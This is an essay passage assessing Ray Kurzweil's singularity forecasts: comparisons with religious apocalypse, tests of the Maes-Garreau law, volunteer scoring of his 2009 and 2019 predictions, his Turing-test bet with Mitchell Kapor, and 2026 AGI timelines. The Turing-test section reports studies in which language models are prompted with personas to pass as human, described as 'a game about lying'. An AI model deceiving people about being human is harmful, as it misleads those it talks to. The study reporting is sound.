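Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, the wish for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. His 2010 book of the same name traces the idea in robotics laboratories, the online world Second Life and the philosophy of mind. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), a shorter account, sets out the parallels as follows.

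| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil makes good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then they die |
| What will put it right | God, following a fixed plan | Evolution, continued by technology |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A machine that runs a copied mind |
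| The dead | Rise again | Return as detailed simulations |
| When | Soon | Soon |

The texts support this well. Moravec, for instance, calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death, and both men argue that a good enough simulation of a dead person would be as good as the original. Geraci admits that the pattern has exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind.

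Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from Kurzweil himself. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called this work a "spiritual quest" in 1999 and wrote of the need for a new religion in 2005. In his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil argued that evolution produces ever greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, all qualities that people have described God as having to an infinite degree. Evolution never reaches infinity, he wrote, but it approaches it quickly, and so moves "in a spiritual direction".

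Still, anyone listing parallels chooses which features to count, as Kurzweil chose his milestones, and the differences are also large. In the Book of Revelation, God judges the dead, punishes the wicked and brings about the new kingdom. Engineers would have to build Kurzweil's future, which has no judgement and no damned, and he expects its benefits to become cheap enough for everyone. Other forecasts also fit much of the pattern. Scientists in the 1950s who warned of nuclear war, using bombs that already existed, described a corrupt order, an approaching destruction by fire and a chance of salvation for those who changed their ways.

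Geraci writes that Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world caused the hopes for AI, not just that the two are similar. His main support is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots share in the Buddha-nature. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the machines. Japanese writers could describe robots in religious terms without imagining an escape from the body, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why people in Japan welcomed robots into ordinary life.

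The contrast between Japan and the United States makes it plausible that religion affects which stories about machines appeal to people. It can't show much more, because the countries differ in many other ways, and two are too few to separate the effect of religion from the rest. Geraci doesn't need a stronger result, because he wants people to notice how these promises influence research funding and public debate, "whether or not they are plausible", and he leaves the accuracy of the forecasts to others.

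### What believers say about their motives

The journalist and astrophysicist Adam Becker looks more closely at Kurzweil's motives in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future. Its chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* begins with Kurzweil's father, a conductor who had fled Austria to escape the Nazis and who died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to make a copy of his father from these, DNA from the grave, and memories that tiny robots will collect from Kurzweil's own brain. He says the copy might be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

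According to Becker, Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology back to this death. *The Singularity Is Near* gives a different origin. Kurzweil concedes there that his expectations appear to resemble those of traditional religions, but denies that he was looking for a substitute for faith. He says he began tracking trends because an inventor needs to know which components will be available and affordable when a product is ready to sell.

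Both accounts may be true, since a person can study computer prices for business reasons and hope for personal ones. If the grief came first, it explains why Kurzweil cared about the answer, but it doesn't change the price of a computer in 1970 or 2000. Nordhaus, who had no stake in the singularity, also found that computing had become enormously cheaper. The hope is more likely to have affected Kurzweil's judgements, such as his assumption that a simulation of a dead man would be as good as the man.

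Other enthusiasts have talked openly about a religious need. Becker quotes Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, who said in 1994 that the need for transcendence was built deep into human beings and that technology would soon be able to satisfy it. Vinge was more guarded. In an afterword to a 1986 novel, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 coincided with what he considered objective evidence for a singularity.

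The philosopher Émile Torres applies the charge to a much larger group, to which Torres once belonged. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, think people should use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, while longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres calls the seven together "a new, secular religion" that atheists invented because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that traditional religion provides.

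Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, though an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without wanting to live forever.

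Brennan does find the label useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would be struck by how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are nothing special.

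Nobody in this exchange surveyed people who expect a singularity. The evidence is remarks by prominent people, who are probably more inclined than most to talk about transcendence. It shows that some of them have religious motives, but not how common such motives are in the whole group.

### Whether an idea's origin counts against it

In 2024 Gebru and Torres argued instead that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any kind of intellectual work) come from twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an answer to why people want to build AGI at all. Becker emphasises science fiction. A 1932 story by John W. Campbell already had computers that designed better computers. In a 1950 story by Isaac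 Asimov, a series of ever more complex machines ends up running the world economy for everyone's good.

The idea of the singularity has at least three proposed ancestors, in the Bible, eugenics and pulp magazines. All three histories could be partly right, but none can show whether machines will outthink people by a given date. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes' theorem in the eighteenth century, valued it partly because he thought it supported the existence of God, but statisticians who don't share his belief use it every day.

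An idea's origin matters more when the dispute is about values. Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of the eugenicists survive among people who build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, which developers can test for safety. Someone could accept that advice and still think AGI is coming soon. Brennan argues that Torres's dispute with longtermists is really about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years.

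Critics may answer that religious predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, so a new one deserves very little trust. This argument judges a forecast by its reference class, meaning how similar forecasts have turned out. A commenter on a LessWrong post about AI forecasts objected that the result depends on which forecasts count as similar. Superhuman AI looks hopeless when grouped with the Rapture, but forecasts about space travel, energy or neuroscience have a mixed record. The commenter called this "reference class tennis" and suspected that people choose the class that gives the answer they already expect. Earlier forecasts of AI itself would be a better class. Many of those failed too, which is a good reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

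The likeness to religion does justify caution about giving much weight to how many people believe in the singularity, because a story that promises eternal life can spread without good evidence. Believers' arguments need the same examination as anyone else's.

Becker concedes that incredulity is no better as a guide. Early in 2020 he saw a graph implying that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of coronavirus cases by the end of March. This seemed too unlikely to be true, but he could find nothing wrong with the graph, and within weeks it proved right. He therefore argues against Kurzweil's data instead of just laughing at the conclusion.

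Kurzweil made incredulity the main subject of a talk about his critics at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he listed things computers now did that critics had said they never would. He also argued against giving up dangerous technologies, because a ban would sacrifice their benefits, require a totalitarian government and drive the research underground. The reporter agreed that incredulity is a weak argument, but complained that Kurzweil had picked easy targets and that the audience was there "for the man, not for the ideas". That supports Horgan's description of these meetings, though physicists with correct theories also draw crowds.

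The same reporter asked whether the singularity would seem ordinary once it arrived, as earlier inventions had. Kurzweil himself had said that people stop marvelling at a machine once they understand it. Aaronson believed the singularity had already begun, and he was still unloading the dishwasher. In this respect the singularity would differ from heaven, which believers do not expect to seem ordinary.

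Some religious people welcome the comparison. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker whose ideas inspired cosmism, taught that humanity had a duty to raise the dead by scientific means. Lincoln Cannon helped to found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Its members believe that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for people to achieve immortality and resurrection. For them, the singularity's likeness to scripture is a reason to believe the forecast. An atheist has no reason to accept that inference, but it is no worse than inferring that a forecast must be wrong because it resembles scripture.

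### Do forecasters choose dates that would save them?

If people believe in the singularity because they fear death, they should tend to predict that it will come just in time to save them. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues seemed to do this. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when people could upload their minds, and compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

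In 2007 Kelly turned the observation into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* states that most favourable predictions about future technology give dates within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and about half gave dates before the forecaster's expected death. That is weak support, because he assumed that everyone would live to be 100. He also suggested a cause other than hope: people find it hard to picture a world in which they are dead, so they place the things they can imagine before their death.

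Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran a better test with a database of predictions going back to 1950. It contained 95 dates for human-level AI, and they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of those 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* includes Sotala's check of the looser claim that people expect AI before they die. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later compared forecasters of different ages.

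| If the claim is true | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates should cluster within five years of the forecaster's expected death | 55 predictions | 12 did (22%) |
| Most dates should fall before death, at an assumed age of 80 | 65 predictions | 31 did (48%) |
| The same, counting only each person's earliest prediction | 46 people | 19 did (41%) |
| Older forecasters should expect a shorter wait | A later version of the database | Correlation of −0.017 |

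If the 55 predicted dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about ten would fall in that window by chance, so twelve is no sign of clustering. The individual results in Sotala's list range from people who expected AI 41 years before their death to people who expected it more than 50 years after.

The comparison by age is the most informative. If every forecaster expected AI to arrive at the end of an 80-year life, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. The actual correlation is −0.017, so a forecaster's age is practically unrelated to the wait they predict.

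These tests use small samples, so they could miss a weak effect. If one forecaster in ten chose a date for personal reasons, that would add only about five predictions to the cluster, which is hard to distinguish from chance. AI Impacts pointed out a more serious limit. Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anybody from dying, whereas uploading might, so wishful thinking should affect predicted dates for uploading much more. Maes had looked at uploading, but nobody has repeated her study with data that others can check.

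Forecasters differ in whether they would probably live to see what they predict. Lanier recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in the early 1980s, expected self-improving robots twenty or thirty years into the next century, when Minsky would have been between 92 and 103. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. Schmidhuber would be 77 in 2040, about when his intervals converge.

For Kurzweil, though, 2029 may be a more relevant date than 2045. In 2024, when he was 76, he said that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for every year that passed, so that they need not die of old age. An American man of 76 can expect to live about another ten years, so 2029 falls about five years before his expected death, as Maes would have predicted. In 2009 Kurzweil hoped that technology could make his body biologically forty again by 2024, which didn't happen. But he also plans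 to have his body frozen if he dies too soon, so he needs a date within his lifetime less than most people do. One person's predictions can't show which of these considerations mattered.

People who predict early dates can also be afraid of what they predict. Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could come soon, and he expects it to kill everyone. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it earlier than people who don't. This would directly test for wishful thinking without relying on anyone's age.

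Armstrong and Sotala did find another pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. If this explains the pattern, the bias comes from career incentives rather than religious faith.

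Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they used recorded how people justified a prediction, not whether they were experts, so Kurzweil and Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. The test of lifespans didn't use that column. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else.

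Enthusiasm could explain that order, but so could selection. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it and have more reason to say so in public. A third possible explanation is that the people closest to the work knew more, and the numbers don't distinguish it from the other two.

Kurzweil's prediction doesn't fit the pattern of a date that keeps being pushed back. In 1999 he expected machines to reach the human level in 2029, then thirty years away, and he has kept that date, which is now three years away.

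## How the dated predictions turned out

The dates of many of Kurzweil's other predictions have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short, unqualified statements, so readers can now check the lists for 2009 and 2019. Several people, including Kurzweil, have done so, and their scores for 2009 range from 30 to 94 percent.

### Kurzweil's own count

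In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108, and he counted 102 of them as correct or nearly so. By October the count of predictions from the same book had risen to 147. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked 115 of these as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The correct and "essentially correct" predictions together total 127, or 86 percent.

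Kurzweil calls a late prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He defends this by pointing out that the book gave its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks something will never happen. It's less useful to an inventor trying to time a product, which was Kurzweil's own reason for tracking trends.

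John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, thought Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His first example in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothes and surroundings, and images would be written directly onto people's retinas. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If it only meant that phones and tablets would do much of the work of computers, that was already happening when Kurzweil spoke, since two well-known smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

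Rennie also took up three-dimensional chips, which Kurzweil had expected to be in common use by 2009. Kurzweil first defended the prediction by writing that "many if not most" semiconductors were already 3-D. Rennie cited a market survey that put such chips at about 6 percent of the non-memory market by 2015. In his October review, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and quoted a forecast that 3-D chips would make up 6 percent of the whole market by 2015. He still insisted that the prediction was not false, but by his own figures it was, though most flash memory has since become three-dimensional.

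### The volunteers' count

Kurzweil had some reason to complain that critics picked out his failures. Stuart Armstrong avoided this problem by having volunteers assess all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, making 531 judgements on a five-point scale from "true" to "false".

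The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* were generous in allowing the predictions two extra years, until 2011, and in counting a trivial prediction as much as a bold one. But they told the volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt to vague wording, and to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group judged the predictions on Youtopia, a website for volunteers. These assessors chose which statements to judge and could see each other's answers, so their result is weaker evidence. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 assessors.

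| Predictions for | Scorer | Statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

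Armstrong measured agreement among the 34 assessors by the standard deviation of their answers to each statement. This would be 0 if they were unanimous, 1.4 if their answers were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if they split evenly between "true" and "false". The average was 0.97, so assessors typically differed by about one step, such as "false" against "weakly false". They were unanimous on five statements, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, and rated each one false. They agreed least on whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

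Only about one judgement in ten was "cannot decide", which counts against Rennie's charge. Most of the predictions were clear enough to be proved wrong, and many were. Kurzweil's later defence of them was more slippery than the predictions themselves. Some predictions were unclear, though. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, had to ask what one sentence about employees' learning meant.

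### Where the gap comes from

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 percent and the volunteers' 42 percent. The "essentially correct" group adds only eight points to his score, and the volunteers also made an allowance for lateness. Most of the gap comes from differences in how people interpreted the predictions.

One vague prediction was that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as watches, rings and earrings. Kurzweil marked it correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a range of clothes with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. His verdict depends on whether "embedded" covers devices that are clipped on or carried in pockets.

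| What the prediction means | 2009 | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People commonly carry small devices with processors in pockets or on sleeves | True | True | True |
| Computers are commonly built into watches | False | False | True |
| They are also commonly built into rings, earrings and clothes | False | False | False |

The first reading was already true in 1999, when many people carried a mobile phone or pager, so on that reading the statement wasn't much of a prediction. The third has not yet come true, even allowing for lateness.

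Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction was precise enough to check without arguing about what it meant. He wrote that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops by 2009, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which was also his estimate for a human brain. The fastest machine in November 2009 managed 1.76 petaflops. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, and both were describing the same error. The record was doubling about every 13 months, so an elevenfold shortfall, or three and a half doublings, amounts to a delay of a little under four years. The record stood at 10.5 petaflops in late 2011 and passed 20 in June 2013, so the prediction is still false if allowed two extra years but true if allowed four.

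Scores also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. If the halves are counted separately, the safe prediction that came true counts as much as the bold one that failed, and the score is 50 percent.

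Lumping statements together can distort the score just as much. Suppose each prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. Counting the parts separately gives a score of 60 percent, requiring at least two to be right gives 65 percent, and requiring all three gives 22 percent. Something like this happened when Armstrong first assessed ten predictions himself. He found half of them at least weakly true, while another reader, who required every part to be right, gave Kurzweil a score of 10 to 20 percent.

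Kurzweil isn't the only forecaster to give his own predictions high marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who had helped make another set of forecasts from the 1990s scored them and found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. The total, 88 percent, is almost the same as Kurzweil's. Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, so they tend to conclude that the predictions said it.

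The volunteers' 42 percent is the better estimate, since they had no stake in the answer and followed rules fixed beforehand. It is still hard to say how good a record that is. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls even 30 percent much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would give. Rennie observed that French households were already booking train tickets on some three million home terminals in 1987, three years before Kurzweil's first book described something similar. A reader of the results proposed using a 1998 book of predictions by a self-described psychic as a control group. The psychic expected the average computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory. The proposal was sensible, because a forecaster should beat a psychic, and preferably also other engineers writing in the same year, but nobody seems to have made the comparison.

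Most of Kurzweil's failed technology predictions were too early, and his score fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to about 24 percent for those twenty years ahead. If his dates are a decade too early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he thought in 1999, the dates become 2059 and 2091. Neither correction seems to fit his AI forecast, which is holding up better than most of his others.

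### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". He takes passing the test to show intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. In 2002, Kapor had bet that computers would not pass by then, with $20,000 at stake to go to a charity of the winner's choice. He thought a machine without a body or a life could not fake the experience that comes with them.

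Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. In each trial three judges interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of conversation. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

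The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the computer is so good that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, it meets the condition in just 9 trials out of 16, or 56 percent, because it has to rank level with or above two of the three real people. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, every such trial meets the first condition too. A session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would succeed 92 percent of the time if it had to pass one of three, 59 percent if it had to pass two, and 18 percent if it had to pass all three. Kapor could therefore win against a flawless machine, unless the committee settles this number first or the machine gets several attempts.

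Published Turing tests have been much shorter. Many last five minutes, a figure from Turing's 1950 paper, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave it as part of a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not as a pass mark. In 2014 organisers used the five-minute figure to announce that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil could have tried to claim his winnings, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims.

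The first strong result came from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without those instructions, they chose it 36 percent of the time. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, gives the comparison figures as 56 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions and 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

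Sharon Temtsin and colleagues objected that Turing set no time limit. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), they let interrogators talk for as long as they liked, and in 37 games only one person mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also describe a longer version of Jones and Bergen's test, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Test | Time | Program | Interrogators who took it for the human |
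|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes, shared | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes, shared | GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | 15 minutes, shared | GPT-5 with a persona | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |

More time probably helps interrogators, but the table can't show how much, because the tests of different lengths also used different programs. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model, and interrogators took its close relative GPT-4o for the human in only 21 percent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. None of the tests gave interrogators close to two hours with each candidate, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, whether Kurzweil would win the bet. Their combined estimate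 of his chances was 85 percent by about late 2025.

Passing the Turing test would mostly show skill at acting, since today's systems would have to hide how much they know and how fast they work to seem human for two hours. Cameron Jones has said that, for the models, the test is a game about lying. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely gave it up as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil might therefore lose the bet on a technicality while being right about what he meant by it. In his own film, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he argued that his vision would still be the correct one, which would be a reasonable reply to Kapor's scepticism.

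### What "human-level" means in 2026

Other people now give dates close to Kurzweil's, but for different achievements. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed asking whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which means a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Digg reported in November that Legg gave Minimal AGI a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

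In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a far more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The medians are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

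| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Passes for human under questioning | By the end of 2029 |
| Legg | Does what an ordinary person's mind can do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters | Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

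The word "every" accounts for some of the twenty-year gap. If AI had a 99 percent chance of reaching the required level in each of a hundred occupations by a given year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37 percent chance of reaching it in all of them. Real occupations aren't independent, but AI still can't reach the level in all of them until it reaches it in the hardest one. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's series of mathematical proofs.

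Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between Legg's date and the panel's, though. Someone who accepts both has to believe that AI will need about two decades to get from an ordinary person's abilities to those of the best professionals in all desk work. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid chain of self-improvement that Good described. Kurzweil's own timetable has sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

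Hassabis and Legg see systems that outsiders don't, but they also run a company that benefits when people expect a lot from AI. Legg's agreement with Kurzweil is not independent support. Legg has said in interviews that reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* helped form Legg's own estimate, which has stayed near 2028 for well over a decade.

### What a correct date would prove

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. The volunteers judged this false for 2019. Within months the COVID-19 pandemic, which had no part in his forecast, made it true in many countries, though the technology had hardly changed.

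Kurzweil's reasons for choosing 2029 were that computers would match the brain's processing power and that researchers would get the software by studying the brain. Cheap computation did turn out to be necessary, but most of the software did not come from studying the brain. A correct date would therefore support the hardware half of his argument, but it would offer little support for the software half and even less for a general law of acceleration, since one success is a small sample. A correct date could also be partly luck, because Armstrong and Sotala found 95 published dates for human-level AI and some were bound to be close. But Kurzweil was already the best-known forecaster on that list, rather than someone picked out afterwards for being close. He also stood by his date while others called it absurd, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

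Kurzweil's success in predicting AI is also little evidence that his forecasts for medicine and nanotechnology were right, and those need to be scored separately. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* thought his software predictions had done much better than those about hardware and biology, which is odd because his law is based on hardware. Speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks all arrived, though sometimes late. He expected carbon nanotube circuits to be widespread by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon.

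In his 1999 book, Kurzweil had high hopes for drugs that starve tumours of their blood supply, but Rennie noticed that he had hedged. In the main text, Kurzweil claims only that the drugs would help to reduce cancer. An invented visitor from the future reports that they have ended most cancers as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. Doctors now use such drugs, which often hold a cancer back for some months, but cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

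His next medical deadline is also 2029, when he expects diligent people to gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. A computer that passes for human in conversation would not show that this had happened. American life expectancy at birth rose from 78.7 years in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about a week per year over a period that included the pandemic. These figures don't refute Kurzweil, because they cover the whole population and he was speaking of people who use the best medicine available. But the annual gain would have to increase about fiftyfold within three years to match the rate he predicts.
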